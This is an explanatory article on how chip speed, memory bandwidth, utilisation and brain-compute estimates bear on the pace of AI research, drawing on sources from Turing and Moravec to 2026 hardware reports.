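# How Hardware Speed and Computer Architecture Affect the Pace of AI Research

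## The ways computing hardware enters AI research

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) needs computers at nearly every stage. Researchers build AI systems out of software, test ideas by running that software, and increasingly hand part of the work to AI programs that run on the same kind of machine. Leading AI companies whose costs are known in enough detail put between 54% and 62% of their budgets into computing, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026.

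Computing hardware raises three separate questions for AI research. The first is whether faster or differently built computers would change how fast the research advances. These computers range from those using next year's chips to molecular computers, which are proposed or experimental machines whose working parts are single molecules or atomically precise structures. The second is whether existing computers are fast enough for the programs researchers hope to write. The third is whether today's AI software is held back by a lack of computing speed or by something else, such as a shortage of ideas, data or people. An answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, existing computers might be fast enough to run a very capable program that nobody yet knows how to write, and faster ones might still help people find it, because finding it takes many trials.

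### What a chip does when a network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. To process text, the computer turns it into numbers and passes them through many layers. In each layer, it multiplies the numbers by tables of parameters and applies a few simpler functions. Multiplying one table of numbers by another is called matrix multiplication, and it consists entirely of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of work in a computation is its total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it completes per second, written FLOP/s.

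Training sets the network's parameters. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, calculates how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time with another batch. The parameters stay fixed after training, and running the finished network is called inference. During inference, a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole network.

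As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. Two of these come from running the network forwards (one multiplication and one addition), and about four come from tracing the error back through it. In a university lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) apply the rule to Llama, a language model with 65.2 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and get about 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP.

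The time a computation takes is the amount of work divided by the speed of the hardware. *How to Scale Your Model*, a Google DeepMind textbook (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), does this calculation in its chapter *All About Rooflines* for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A trillion FLOP takes it about a millisecond. Training Llama would take one H100 about seventeen and a half years, or a thousand H100s a little over six days if they could share the work perfectly. In practice, training takes longer, partly because chips spend time fetching numbers from memory.

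An ordinary computer's central processor would do far worse still. It has a small number of large, versatile cores, which suit programs with many branching decisions. Matrix multiplication needs little of that versatility. Each entry in the resulting table can be calculated independently, so thousands of small, simple cores can share the work, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is even more specialised. The textbook's chapter *How to Think About TPUs* describes it as basically one core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Chips like these, which do many similar calculations at once, are called accelerators. They gain speed by giving up performance on other kinds of calculation, according to a primer on AI chips from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre.

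How efficiently a network design runs on existing hardware affects which ideas researchers pursue. Austin and colleagues write that promdesigns routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. In their view, a design that gains 20% on a test but loses 20% of the chip's efficiency has no net benefit. A differently built computer could therefore matter even if it ran today's networks no faster, by making another kind of network practical to try.

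### Training, experiments and inference

"Compute" is the computing power used for AI, and it is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. AI developers use it in three ways. Training compute produces a finished model. Experiment compute powers trial runs that test research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs trained models for customers or for the researchers themselves.

Training finished models takes a small part of AI companies' research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.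 Experiments use chips less efficiently, since machines sit idle between runs and some jobs fail, so their share of the computation was probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small project from March 2026, shows all three uses. It gave an AI agent (a language model that can act on a computer) one file of code that trains a small language model on a single GPU. The agent edits the file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks whether it has become better at predicting text it has not seen, keeps or discards the change, and starts again, completing about twelve experiments an hour. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a two-day session ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster.

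Suppose the GPU ran twice as fast. The agent could do the same amount of training in two and a half minutes and test more ideas per hour. Or it could do twice as much training in each five-minute trial, which would make the trial a better guide to what works at a larger size. The agent also needs inference time to read each result and write the next change. If that took, say, one minute, each round would last six minutes. Doubling the speed of the training chip alone would cut this to three and a half minutes, and doubling the speed of the agent's chip as well would cut it to three.

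Training the final model comes last. Karpathy's agent works on a cut-down version of nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPUs for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000, and by January 2026 nanochat could train a slightly better model on eight H100s in 3.04 hours for about $73. Better chips and better software both contributed to that drop. An even faster chip would save an hour or two on a nanochat run, which hardly matters, but it would matter a good deal to a company whose final run lasts months.

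Karpathy notes that, because of the five-minute limit, the search finds the best model for the machine it runs on, and results from different machines are not comparable. On a faster computer, the search might select different models as well as testing more candidates.

Inference used to be the least important of the three for research, but that is changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Developers can also trade one use of compute for another. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, assumes that, within limits, ten to a hundred times more inference compute, spent on longer reasoning or repeated attempts, can replace ten times more training compute. A company pays to train a model once and can then copy it freely, but it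 pays for inference every time the model is used.

### Throughput and serial speed

"Faster" can mean higher throughput, which is the total work finished in a given time, or higher serial speed, which is how fast a chain of steps can run when each step must wait for the one before. Suppose a bakery has one oven, which bakes one loaf in forty minutes. If the baker buys nine more ovens, the bakery can bake ten loaves every forty minutes, but a customer who orders one loaf still waits forty minutes. The new ovens raise throughput but not serial speed.

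Now suppose the baker is developing a new recipe and tastes each loaf before deciding what to change in the next. An eight-hour day allows twelve rounds of baking and tasting. With ten ovens, the baker can try ten variations in each round, or 120 loaves in all. A single oven that baked a loaf in four minutes would also produce 120 loaves, but in 120 rounds, so the baker could use what was learned from every earlier loaf to improve the next.

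AI research involves both parallel and serial work. The multiplications within a training step can run at the same time, but the steps must run in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A language model also has to choose its ninth word before its tenth. Karpathy's agent runs a single sequence of experiments, each building on changes that earlier ones justified. Kahn quotes Karpathy's plan to replace it with many agents exploring in parallel, like a research community instead of one doctoral student.

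A company can increase throughput fairly directly by buying more chips, but serial speed is harder to buy. Spreading one job over more chips usually shortens it, but the chips have to exchange results. Austin and colleagues explain that once this exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, adding chips no longer speeds up the job in proportion.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

Developers buy so much compute because models improve predictably with it. A scaling law is a simple formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. The best-known ones come from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. According to Lockwood's summary, Hoffmann's group found that as compute grows, parameters and training text should grow in roughly equal proportions. By the six-FLOP rule,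 a hundred times more compute should then go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text. Scaling laws also make small experiments worth running, because a researcher can try an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate the results to larger ones.

A newsletter essay from Epoch AI defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability when algorithms or data improve. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

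A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs a laboratory about $2.2 million if it rents H100s for $2 an hour and runs them at a quarter of their peak speed, assumptions within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. If someone then finds a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, the laboratory can repeat its old result for about $220,000. It can also keep its compute budget at 10²⁴ FLOP and train a model that would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $22 million with the old method. Its effective compute has risen tenfold without faster chips.

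The arithmetic assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs. Some software improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with training compute, so it is hard to divide the credit for them between software and hardware. Estimates of the yearly gain from software also vary widely, from 1.1 times to 300 times in the studies that the essay collects. Effective compute measures throughput, and *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the difference between serial and parallel work. The measure does show that a company can benefit from a better algorithm on every chip it already owns, but has to buy new chips to benefit from a better chip design.

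### How fast chips are improving

The performance of a single AI chip, measured in operations per second, has grown about 60% a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's overview. Some of this growth came from using fewer bits to represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room for further reductions. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports slower growth, 36% a year, at a constant 16 bits. The lower rate seems the safer guide to the next ten years. Both rates measure throughput, so a chain of dependent steps may not have sped up as much.

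Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This measure counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, so lower-precision arithmetic does not inflate it. But the series covers only twelve quarters, and the growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure also relies on manufacturers' specified peak speeds.

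Performance per watt grows about 40% a year by the usual estimate, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which means it doubles about every two years. The 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. Its example, a 2024 chip with three times the performance per watt of one from 2020, works out at 32%. The true rate seems to be somewhere between 30% and 40%.

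Buying more chips has added at least as much computing power as improving them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times more computing power each year, the remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from extra spending. Epoch AI also reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled, so the average computing power per chip rose by about a fifth.

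The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than either the number or the performance of chips, because companies also let the runs last longer. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that 40% of the growth came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that the largest will reach that length around 2027, which would limit further growth from longer runs.

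### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on all three questions is indirect, because no one can run a controlled experiment that changes the computers available to the whole research field. Comparisons with the human brain bear on whether existing machines are fast enough in principle, but reveal little about what present programs need. Measurements of running systems show where those programs spend their time. Experiments that give old and new methods equal compute can separate the effect of a better idea from that of a bigger machine, but they are mostly small. Statistics on past models cover large systems but depend on strong assumptions. Economic models use such estimates to calculate how far researchers and compute can replace each other. Company records, interviews and surveys show what laboratories buy and what their staff are short of, and chip shortages come closest to a natural experiment.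 The evidence on unconventional machines is thinner, consisting of laboratory tests of a few chips and, for most molecular computers, design calculations.

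## Comparisons with the brain: whether existing machines are fast enough in principle

The human brain is the only known system with all of a person's mental abilities, and people have used it since the first electronic computers to judge how powerful a machine would have to be to match those abilities. Early AI researchers mostly thought that their computers were nearly powerful enough and that programming them was the hard part.

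In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought computers were probably already fast enough to play it well, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, but he expected 10⁹ to be enough for the game and thought 10⁷ practical with the technology of the day. The remaining problem was writing the program. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

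The thousandfold advantage is in serial speed, because it compares one computer component with one neuron. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons working at the same time, while a computer of 1950 did roughly one operation at a time, so the brain's throughput was perhaps a hundred million times higher.

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 meeting that gave AI its name, shared Turing's view. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". McCarthy still held this view decades later, when he wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?* that he thought the computers of thirty years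 before had been fast enough, if people had known how to program them.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Hans Moravec, a robotics student in McCarthy's own laboratory at Stanford, thought the opposite. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, calculated that the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was about a million times weaker than the brain. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation. A separate calculation from the number of neurons and how often they can fire gave a similar gap, and Moravec expected falling prices to close it in about ten years.

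He thought that with enough speed, researchers could try crude methods that needed a lot of computation, compare them by experiment and refine whatever worked, as aircraft designers did once they had powerful engines. He did not think speed would produce intelligence by itself, but without it researchers had to look for efficient methods that might not exist. This claim about the pace of research could be true even if the figure of a million were badly wrong.

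McCarthy replied within the month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a large image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could have demonstrated it slowly.

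The objection is a good argument against the idea that researchers already had a working program and lacked only a faster machine to run it. It is weaker against Moravec's point about experiments, since a researcher who waits two days for each result can run few of them. McCarthy partly conceded this, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the breakthrough had not come after ten years because AI researchers' machines were too slow. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but laboratories bought cheaper ones, so the power available to a single AI program stayed near one million instructions per second (MIPS).

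The 1998 paper also gives a new estimate of the brain's computing speed, based on the retina. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030, and humanlike robots to be developed without molecular or quantum computers.

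The scaling step is the least reliable part of the estimate. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³, according to his *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between small groups of cortical neurons and got 10¹⁶.

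The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between speed and progress. He said that progress had followed computing power in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processing speed. In other fields, a lack of knowledge might be holding back progress. Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's reasoning, funders should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec, the leading advocate of raw computing power, answered that it was the "pacing factor" in the circumstances of the time, but that ten researchers with enormous machines could not do enough trial and error. He therefore thought that a shortage of researchers would limit progress at some point.

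### Carlsmith's estimate

The most thorough estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and gives most weight to a method that counts the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses each second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within this range and that slower chemical signals add little.

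Carlsmith's own summary compares this with three other methods:

- Scaling up from artificial networks that do part of the brain's work gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for networks that recognise images. Networks that imitate the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.
- The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer doing standard arithmetic on 20 watts could not exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
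- Comparing how fast brains and computers move information gives anything from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷, though Carlsmith did not check these figures closely.

Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that doing so takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

A single H100 runs at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, almost exactly the central figure. The table also includes a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size companies have operated since 2024.

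| FLOP/s for one brain | Place in Carlsmith's estimate | H100s needed | Brains matched by 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of main range | 0.01 | 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of main range | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10²¹ | Less than 10% chance of needing more | 1 million | 0.1 |

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, but the H100 dates from 2022, and at 36% growth a year a 2026 chip would be about three times as fast. Across Carlsmith's main range of estimates, a large AI company therefore already owns enough hardware to match the arithmetic of at least a thousand brains.

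Carlsmith's figures could still be far too high, because a design more efficient than the brain's might do the same tasks with less computation. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks a better design would need less. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming card would be enough to run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on the system's efficiency. The card he had in mind performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so home computers reached about the 10¹⁴ that Moravec predicted, more or less on time.

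Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, an engineer who works on AI chips calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic for 68 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. Storing one byte per connection would take 68 terabytes, the memory of about 850 H100s. Byrnes replied that a program need not copy the brain neuron by neuron, and guessed that counting synapses overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If so, one to nine H100s would have enough memory. Nobody knows how much the brain stores, so this disagreement is hard to settle.

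### Running a mind and training one

All these figures are for running a finished system. Training one takes far more computation, since every example needs its own run. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The ratio is larger for language models. Llama uses about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token, and its training took four trillion times that.

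A similar calculation for one person gives a smaller number. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the first thirty years of life take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly twice the compute used to train Llama and would cost a couple of million dollars in rented H100 time. But a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, while AI researchers have to find a structure for their systems. Turing wrote that researchers shouldn't count on finding a good child machine at the first attempt, and would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. A computer fast enough to run a mind, or even to train one, may therefore be much too slow to search for the right structure.

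AI laboratories used PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Moravec put their speed at just under a million instructions per second. If each instruction did one FLOP, a PDP-10 with enough memory would take a day and a half to produce one token from Llama. Training Llama would take about 17 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. Some unknown program might have made a PDP-10 intelligent, as McCarthy believed, but the method that eventually worked could not have, and nobody could have discovered on such machines that it worked. Moravec seems closer to the truth than McCarthy on this point, at least for research as it actually went.

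### Hardware overhang

If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right program. When they find it, they may have far more computing power than it needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which people can use large quantities of existing hardware to run powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists.

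*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes how this would affect the speed of later progress, and Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the reasoning. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as someone can barely afford to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so further progress will be about as gradual as the growth of hardware. If software is the obstacle, human-level AI will come later, on machines much better than it needs, and its owners can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. Progress could be abrupt if those copies do AI research.

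Sandberg leaned towards the view that software was the obstacle to progress in AI. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He thought that the missing inventions were rare and that experiments had to be done one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for one year could probably not match 1,000 working for ten.

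Developments since then fit neither branch well. Language models improved steadily as companies used more compute to train them, and the largest were close to the limit of what a company could afford, so hardware limited their progress. Yet there is plenty of computing power for copies, because running a trained network takes much less of it than training does. At peak speed, the thousand H100s that could ideally train Llama in six days could then run some 750,000 copies, each producing ten tokens a second. Memory limits would cut that number, and paying customers already use much of the industry's capacity, but the difference in computing needs between training and running creates an overhang even when hardware is the bottleneck. Shulman and Sandberg missed this because they considered only the computing power needed to run an AI.

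The systems of 2026 also show that ordinary digital chips can support much of what Turing and the Dartmouth group had in mind. Language models hold typed conversations, and agents like Karpathy's improve AI software. They do this with less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to produce ten tokens a second, a fiftieth of that estimate. Where such a model falls short of a person, its running speed is probably not the reason, though a larger or longer training run might have improved it.

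Old machines can have unused potential. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer plays at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Chess is a narrow case, though, and hippke also found that neural-network chess programs adapt less well to slow hardware. Moravec had earlier written in *Ripples and Puddles* that existing hardware could plausibly be sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

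Small machines are becoming able to run more capable general-purpose AI, but Byrnes's claim about a single gaming card remains untested. At a 2026 conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), a developer ran frontier models on home computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, about twenty times as much as the card has. Byrnes had in mind a different, more efficient kind of program, which nobody has written. If such a program can be written, it would make possible a scenario that Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* takes from earlier writers, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months, using very little compute.

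How much overhang remains depends on how much more efficient software can become. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, once AI systems have automated AI research, software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches practical limits, so even at the low end one chip could eventually do the work of a million. Brain comparisons do little to narrow that range because they estimate how much computing power is enough, not the minimum needed.

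## Measurements of running systems: what slows current AI software

Comparisons with the brain count the arithmetic a machine could do, but engineers who measure running AI systems find that they do much less. The best published training runs on thousands of chips reach about half of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, some recent ones reach about a fifth, and a chip generating text for a single user can reach less than 1%. The rest of the time, the arithmetic units wait for numbers from memory, for results from other chips, or for some other program to finish. Computing speed therefore only partly limits current AI software, and faster arithmetic would help some programs a lot and others hardly at all.

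### Arithmetic or data movement

Before a chip can calculate with a number, it has to fetch it from memory. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes it can move per second. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to tell whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. They divide the FLOP it performs by the bytes it moves to and from memory, and call the result its operational intensity. The program's speed then cannot exceed

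attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operational intensity).

A program is memory-bound if its intensity, the amount of work it does on each byte, is below the processor's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up such a program. Above this threshold, called the ridge point, a program is compute-bound. On a graph of speed against intensity, the maximum speed rises until the ridge point and is flat beyond it.

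Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed but the same peak memory bandwidth, so the ridge point moved from 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. A program that performed one FLOP per byte gained nothing from the extra arithmetic speed, one that performed two could run about twice as fast, and only programs above 4.4 could get the full benefit.

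AI chips have much higher ridge points. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists that chip's speed on 8-bit numbers as 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes (8 terabytes, or TB) a second, so a program needs about 560 FLOP per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two large tables can reach this, because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that on the older H100 each table needs about 900 rows and columns.

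### Why a single conversation is slow

Generating text for one user has a much lower intensity than this. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The B200 has to read all 70 billion bytes to produce a token, and it can do that 114 times a second. The arithmetic takes two FLOP per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ per token, which the chip could do about 32,000 times a second. Memory therefore limits the chip to 114 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the limit to 229 tokens a second, but faster arithmetic would not change it.

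The gap is wider on Rubin, the B200's successor, which NVIDIA now has in full production.

| | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Ceiling from memory, one user | 114 tokens/s | 274 tokens/s |
| Ceiling from arithmetic | 32,000 tokens/s | 125,000 tokens/s |
| Users needed to balance the two | 281 | 456 |

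An NVIDIA engineering article gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s, which would raise the one-user ceiling to 314. The article describes text generation as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". Memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

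Companies that serve models get around the problem by batching, or generating text for many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to calculate the next token for everyone in the batch. With 281 users, the B200 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading parameters, and it can in principle produce 32,000 tokens a second. Batching raises throughput but not serial speed, since each user still gets 114 tokens a second.

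It also cannot close the gap completely. A language model keeps a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Users share the parameters, but each has a separate cache, and the chip has to read every cache at every step. With long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). If caches filled the rest of the B200's 180 gigabytes, the chip would have to read its whole memory at every step, which it can do only 44 times a second. Each of the 281 users would get 44 tokens a second, and the total would fall to about 12,500, less than 40% of the arithmetic ceiling.

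Reading a prompt suits these chips much better than generating text. All the words are available at the start, so the chip processes them together and reuses each parameter many times. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a Chinese language model, moves about 100 times more data per FLOP when it generates text than when it reads a prompt.

An operator can make text appear faster for one user by splitting the model over several chips, each of which reads only its own part. NVIDIA sells a machine with eight B200s and a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, which raises the ceiling to about 914 tokens a second. But the chips have to combine their results within each layer, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the delay for each exchange among eight chips at roughly 10 microseconds. If the model has 80 layers with two exchanges in each, the delays add 1.6 milliseconds per token to the 1.1 milliseconds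 needed to read the parameters, and the ceiling drops to about 370 tokens a second. Because the messages are small, Ma and Patterson consider the delay in the links more important here than their bandwidth. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that most buyers need chips with less arithmetic capacity and more memory, and several companies already build chips meant to remove the memory limit.

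### How much arithmetic training runs use

Training should suit accelerators better, because each step processes millions of tokens together. The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of tokens processed per second times the FLOP needed per token, divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%.

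Some large training runs have reached this level. Llama's training ran at 49.5% on 2,048 chips, according to a calculation in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, a figure quoted in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Two newer reports give much lower figures. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% on up to 512 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports 21%, during steady running, for the company Reflection's training of its Beam model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips.

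A low MFU doesn't always mean waste. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so each token uses 23.4 billion of the model's 501 billion parameters. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right sub-networks, so they communicate more per FLOP. Such a model can be cheaper to train than a conventional one of the same ability and still have a lower MFU. Beam's MFU fell to 7.7% when Reflection trained it on very long texts, but the chips were probably busier than that suggests, because the MFU formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows quickly with the length of the text.

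Small models have a different problem, the fixed time needed to start each calculation. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes models of several sizes trained on four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed 664,000 tokens a second, and one with 6 billion processed 45,000. By the six-FLOP rule, these speeds are roughly 16% and 41% of peak. The small model's calculations finish so quickly that starting them takes up much of the run. Many research experiments use models of this size, so a chip with more peak arithmetic might hardly speed them up. Recommendation systems, which mostly look up entries in huge tables, can reach an even smaller share of peak. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for one of them.

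Communication accounts for much of the time lost in large runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the time spent exchanging parameters and corrections at 10% to 15% on 64 GPUs. Engineers often also divide a model's layers into stages that run on different chips. In training, each batch passes forwards through the stages and then back, so the last stages wait at the start and end of the batch, and the first ones wait in the middle. This waiting takes up another 15% to 25% in the guide's example with four stages.

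*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned stops, but more than 90% of the time still went to useful training because software handled nearly all the restarts. A single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others, and midday heat changed the speed of the whole system by 1% to 2%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how ByteDance later kept 97% of the time productive over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

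Beam's main run lasted 21.9 days and restarted 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to full speed. Steps that contributed to the final model took up only 77% of the run, and MFU averaged 18% over all the steps that ran. So about 14% of the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed over the three weeks went into the final model. The same chips running at peak speed throughout would have done that work in about three days.

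Low utilisation reduces the benefit of faster arithmetic. Suppose that a chip runs at its peak speed whenever it calculates, and that the waiting time stays the same. Doubling the arithmetic speed would then make a run with 50% utilisation 33% faster, and a run with 21% utilisation only 12% faster. Hardware still matters, since a company can train more by buying more chips.

### Limits on very large runs

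Erdil, then at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get before data movement slowed it. As engineers divide the work among more chips, each chip gets smaller tables of numbers and does less arithmetic for every byte it exchanges. They estimated that with 2024 hardware and three months of training, utilisation would begin to fall beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, around a hundred times the largest run at that time. They expected developers to reach that size in about three years.

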